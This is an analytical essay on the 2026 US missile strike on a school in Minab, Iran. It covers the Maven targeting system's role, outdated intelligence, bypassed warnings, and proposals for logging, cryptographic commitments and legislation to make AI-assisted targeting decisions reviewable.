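According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, by 2016 the building had a new use and a wall separated it from the base. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, and that an internet search could have turned up the school.

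The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says an American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors had reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

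Three sources told CNN that senior officers had also received more general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* says that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

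The analyst's note and these alerts have different consequences for blame. The note was about this site, but the commanders apparently never saw it. They did receive the alerts, which were about the age of the intelligence, and none of these reports says that an alert mentioned a school. A commander who bypassed the alerts may therefore not have known that children were in the building, but had been warned that the listing might be wrong. Under the test the Yugoslav tribunal applied to Galić, that warning could be enough to count against the commander.

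The bombing of Iran began at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, as Cohen notes, while Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Of these counts, the only one that does not come from Iranian officials or media is by a United Nations fact-finding mission, which counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

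### The unpublished inquiry

President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. ProPublica reports that the next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the area beside the school, and that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By then, Reuters had already reported that investigators in an initial military inquiry thought American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev.

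After a strike, the military normally checks whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, then review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources say the military finished the basic checks within a week, but that nobody had ordered the full review by early July. They called the lack of a full review unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

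A general from outside Central Command ran a separate inquiry, which included interviews with people involved in the strike. The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. An American official told CNN that publication was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

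In September the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. EconoTimes quotes the crime as attacking a civilian object and Shalev quotes it as launching an indiscriminate attack, and the mission may have found grounds for both. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. It could count the dead and identify a missile from the outside, but both crimes depend partly on what the attackers knew, and the United States holds the evidence of that.

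The law of armed conflict requires a state to investigate a suspected violation, but no treaty clearly requires it to publish what it finds. When asked whether he would release the report, Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive one and suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated". Any image can now plausibly be called AI-generated, so an inquiry needs to be able to prove where its evidence came from and that nobody has changed it.

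### Two accounts of AI's part

Albergotti reported in March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who build target lists, although many people had blamed AI at first. They said the Minab compound was probably a "deliberate" target, meaning analysts had selected it long in advance and kept it on a list compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the list again in the last day or two before the strike, but without comparing old and new photographs they would have had little reason to doubt the entry. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the mistake, because software can compare images pixel by pixel and search far more public information than an analyst can.

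Bloomberg's later investigation gives AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes, its sources were people involved in the internal review. They said that military records labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Palantir's Maven Smart System then recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

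In both accounts, the database was wrong before any software used it, but the accounts differ on whether Maven's recommendation led people to skip checks they would otherwise have made. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry. Much of what Albergotti's sources said was about how the military normally selects targets, and they could not say whether anyone had requested a computer comparison of the images. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, and it is compatible with either account, because a person can make the final decision and still have trusted the software too much.

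People who talk to reporters may have a reason to shift blame, such as an officer who bypassed an alert and would rather blame the software, or a company that sells targeting software and would rather blame the officer. A record of who opened the Minab entry, what was on the screen and how long the person looked at it would be better evidence of overreliance than anyone's recollection.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. A program that compares target entries with public maps could well have found this school. But commanders would have received the finding as another alert, and they had already bypassed the alerts they had.

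### What a perfect explanation would have revealed

A complete and faithful explanation of why Maven recommended the site might have been, on Bloomberg's account, "the database lists this site as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, and such facilities have high priority on the first day". With that explanation, Central Command could search for other recommendations based on equally old entries, and investigators could rule out some other causes, such as software that had mistaken a crowd of children for troops.

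The explanation would not establish why the entry was wrong. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dates from about 2019, some three years after the building had been walled off from the base, so its age may not have been the main problem. Perhaps someone looked at a photograph that showed the wall and missed it, as Albergotti's sources suggest, or perhaps nobody compared the photograph with an even older label. A misreading calls for better analysts rather than newer photographs, but better analysts would not help if nobody asked them to look. To tell which failure occurred, an investigator would need the dates of the image and the label, and a record of who had examined them.

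A faithful explanation of Maven's output would also leave out the analyst's note, because the note was in a system with no link to the target database and so could not have affected the output. For the same reason, testing the model by changing its inputs would not reveal the note. Investigators found it because they looked at what the organisation knew, not only at what the software had used.

The explanation would also lack information about the people involved. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the inquiry had not yet established why the military used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. According to The Decoder, it is also unclear whether Central Command started target vetting, an optional procedure in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. These questions are about what people did and when, and no one could answer them from a model's weights,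 even with complete access.

Judged by the five tests for an explanation, a perfect account of Maven's output would be faithful. It would answer a question about the software but not the question of whether the strike was lawful, and an opponent without access could not check it. It would cover one link in the chain from a database clerk to a commander, and it would not establish what anyone in that chain knew on 28 February.

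### Keeping records so that others can review the decision

The technology law scholars Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argued for records on these grounds well before the strike, in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They borrow the idea of reviewability from administrative law, in which a court reviews how an official reached a decision as well as the result. They argue that explanations of a model leave out too much for such a review, because an automated decision is a process that involves people and organisations and begins long before the model runs. Their framework divides this process into commissioning the system, building the model, using it to make decisions, and investigating those decisions afterwards. At each stage, somebody should work out which records a later reviewer would need.

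The framework fits Minab well. A log of Maven alone would begin on the day Maven read the database entry. Records of the earlier stages would include the decision to leave two databases unconnected, the delays to the replacement for MIDB, and the staff cuts that Bloomberg linked to the lack of a civilian-harm assessment. Officials far above the officer who approved the strike made these choices, which an inquiry limited to the log would miss.

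A record is useful only if people can trust it. Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), address this with a technique from cryptography called a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In a simple version:

1. When the model produces an output, the army assembles a record *m* containing the inputs, the model version and the output.
2. It picks a random number *r* and computes *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*), where *H* is a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters.
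3. It gives *c* to an outside body, such as a court or an inspector general, and keeps *m* and *r* secret.
4. If there is an inquiry, the army hands over *m* and *r*, and the outside body computes *H* again and compares the result with *c*.

Nobody can work out the record from *c* or, in practice, find a different record that gives the same *c*. In the toy example, a clerk corrected the database the morning after the strike. If the army had then submitted the corrected entry as the one the model had used, the string computed from it would not have matched *c*.

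Kroll and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let an organisation prove that the rule and inputs it committed to produced the stated output, without revealing the rule or the inputs. Their main aim is what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation applies the same rule to everyone and does not invent one afterwards. They argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. It is not sufficient because a reader cannot tell whether the published code is the code that ran.

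These methods prove that nobody has altered a record, but not that the record was true. The Minab entry would have passed every such check. A commitment could still have prevented an argument over what the entry contained that morning or whether an image in the file was genuine.

The EU's AI Act turns part of this into law. Article 12 requires developers to build high-risk systems that automatically log events throughout their working life. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Logs from these systems must include when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

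That list is close to what an inquiry into Minab would need, because it covers the database and the people who checked the output, but it omits the age of the database entry and how long the people spent checking. Six months is also short, since the Pentagon's report was still unpublished in late August, six months after the Minab strike. These duties would not have applied to Maven anyway because of the Act's military exclusion, and even the civilian systems in Annex III have until December 2027 to comply.

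Combining these proposals with the open questions about Minab gives a list of what a sufficient record would hold.

| What the record holds | What it could settle about Minab |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and date | Whether the label or the photograph was out of date, and by how much |
| The databases the platform searched | Whether it could have found the analyst's note |
| The model version and settings | Whether investigators are testing the software that ran |
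| The output, saved at the time | Whether Maven recommended the site, and how highly it ranked it |
| What each operator saw, and for how long | Whether the date and the alert were on the screen, and whether anyone had time to read them |
| Overrides and bypassed warnings, with names and reasons | Whether somebody bypassed the alert for this site or for the whole list at once |
| Each approval, with the checks behind it | Whether vetting took place, and who accepted the target without it |

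The time spent on a screen can be misleading. An officer who spent twenty seconds on an entry may have approved it without thinking, or a colleague may have spent an hour on it the day before. A log also shows only that a window was open, not that anyone was looking at it. An investigator would have to compare the log with the other approvals and the testimony.

A bypassed warning is the most valuable entry because software can require people to explain it at the time. If the platform had required a name and a one-sentence reason before anyone could bypass an alert, investigators would have had the reason the officer gave before the children died. It might have been insincere, but the officer could not have tailored it to what happened later. Having to write a reason might also have made somebody check before bypassing the alert.

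### What Congress proposed

Several US senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, before the details of the bypassed warnings came out. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them. Four bear on records and responsibility:

- Senator Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would require the department to keep records relating to targeting decisions.
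- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would require documentation and a means of auditing high-consequence uses of AI.
- Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would make one named commander answerable, under both military law and international law, for every engagement or type of engagement. It would also set up repositories of incidents and system failures.
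- The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, concentrates on certification and testing but also provides for monitoring after a system enters service.

Naming a commander beforehand would help with the problem of many hands, because a board of inquiry would at least know whom to question first, but it would not establish fault. A commander who had relied on a database that others failed to correct might be a convenient person to blame, particularly if the commander was named for a whole class of engagements and never looked at the individual targets.

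Just Security finds that the bills give little guidance on what information the department must keep to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision or explain it to the civilians affected. They also cover technical failures more fully than harm to civilians. That emphasis matters because, on Bloomberg's account, Maven may not have failed technically. It recommended a site that its database described as a military facility, so an officer required to report system failures could honestly have reported none. The bills also concentrate on autonomous weapons and the final decision to use force, while the mistake at Minab began in the preparation of the target list.

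Some of these ideas reached the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, for fiscal year 2027. The two chambers prepared different versions in the summer:

| | Senate version | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A repository of failures of autonomous weapons and military AI (section 1647) | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (section 1502) |
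| Responsibility | A clear, accountable human chain of command for any use of force (section 1653) | Requirements on human responsibility in an updated Directive 3000.09 (section 1524) |
| Records | No general duty to keep records of targeting decisions in Just Security's summary | Requirements on auditability and traceability in the same update (section 1524) |

The House's section 1524 would have been the most relevant to a case like Minab. It would extend the directive beyond weapons to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, a description that fits Maven as Bloomberg's sources saw it. But the department would write the requirements and so decide what counts as an adequate record of its own decisions.

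Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December 2026. It was then a bill for introduction in the House and still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, contain no section on records of AI-assisted targeting. The nearest headings concern a repository for test and evaluation, a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem" and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. The chambers had placed their targeting provisions in much later parts of their bills, so these two titles do not show whether sections 1524, 1647 or 1653 survived the negotiations.

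### Objections to relying on records

A log can be complete without explaining why a model made an error. If a neural network misidentifies a school as a barracks in a clear, recent photograph, the record will contain the photograph, the model version and the wrong answer, but not the reason for it. Experts still need the record to investigate, because they have to rerun the same version on altered photographs to look for the feature that caused the error. At Minab, where the fault lay in the data, investigators seem to have found much of the cause without having to understand a model.

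Records can also give an organisation the appearance of control. The analyst's 2019 note and the alerts were both records, but they did not protect the school because nobody with authority read the note or had to act on the alerts. A duty to keep records will help only the inquiry unless somebody also has a duty to read them and the power to stop a strike.

The number of records makes reading them all difficult. According to Just Security, the monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli strikes in Iran over 40 days. At half an hour per full record, reviewing them all would take 8,500 hours, more than four years' work for one person. No army will do that during a war, but an army can use the records without reading every one. A computer could list all the approved targets whose imagery was more than five years old, or every alert that somebody bypassed in under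 a minute, and staff could examine those and a random sample of the rest. An inquiry into one strike needs only the records connected with that strike. Volume is therefore a better argument against reviewing every record by hand than against keeping the records.

If an army cannot review its approvals even afterwards, without the time pressure of combat, the officers who approved more than 1,000 targets on the first day are unlikely to have examined each one carefully.

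Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. An army has good reason to keep targeting records from the public, since they contain intelligence sources and could help an enemy hide. But according to Cohen's sources, Central Command also "locked down" what investigators had learned from the interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see it, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. Hiding a fault in the target list from the military's own pilots and planners does not protect intelligence sources. Congress had not seen the reports either, and the senators had asked only for an unclassified account.

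Commitments would reduce this problem a little. An inspector general or a congressional committee could hold the sealed strings for every strike without learning anything secret, and later confirm that a record shown in a closed hearing was the original. The commitments could not force the department to produce a record, but they would make a refusal visible.

The hardest objection is that the party under investigation keeps the records. Central Command officers created the coordinates for the strike, and the general's findings went to Central Command, which held them for months. Moving the work to another agency does not necessarily help. Cohen's sources thought the Defense Intelligence Agency should have carried out the full review, but that agency supplied the outdated data and runs the database. The American official who defended the decision not to use that agency said the inquiry had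 to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. That was a good reason to choose an outside general and also not to leave the findings with Central Command.

The agency may have had another reason for caution. After American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, its review contradicted the president's claim that the strikes had destroyed the programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. Analysts who remember this may write less down or not volunteer for the next review. No rule on logging can prevent that. But automatic logs depend less on courage than written assessments do, because the software creates them before anyone knows the strike will be embarrassing.

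A law could require the army to send a copy of each log, or at least a cryptographic commitment to it, to a body outside the chain of command within hours of a strike. Investigators could then detect later changes and know which records to ask for. They could still miss an important order given by telephone or a date that was false when a clerk entered it. To find those, an inquiry has to compare the log with evidence that the army doesn't control, such as commercial satellite images, videos and the accounts of people in Minab.
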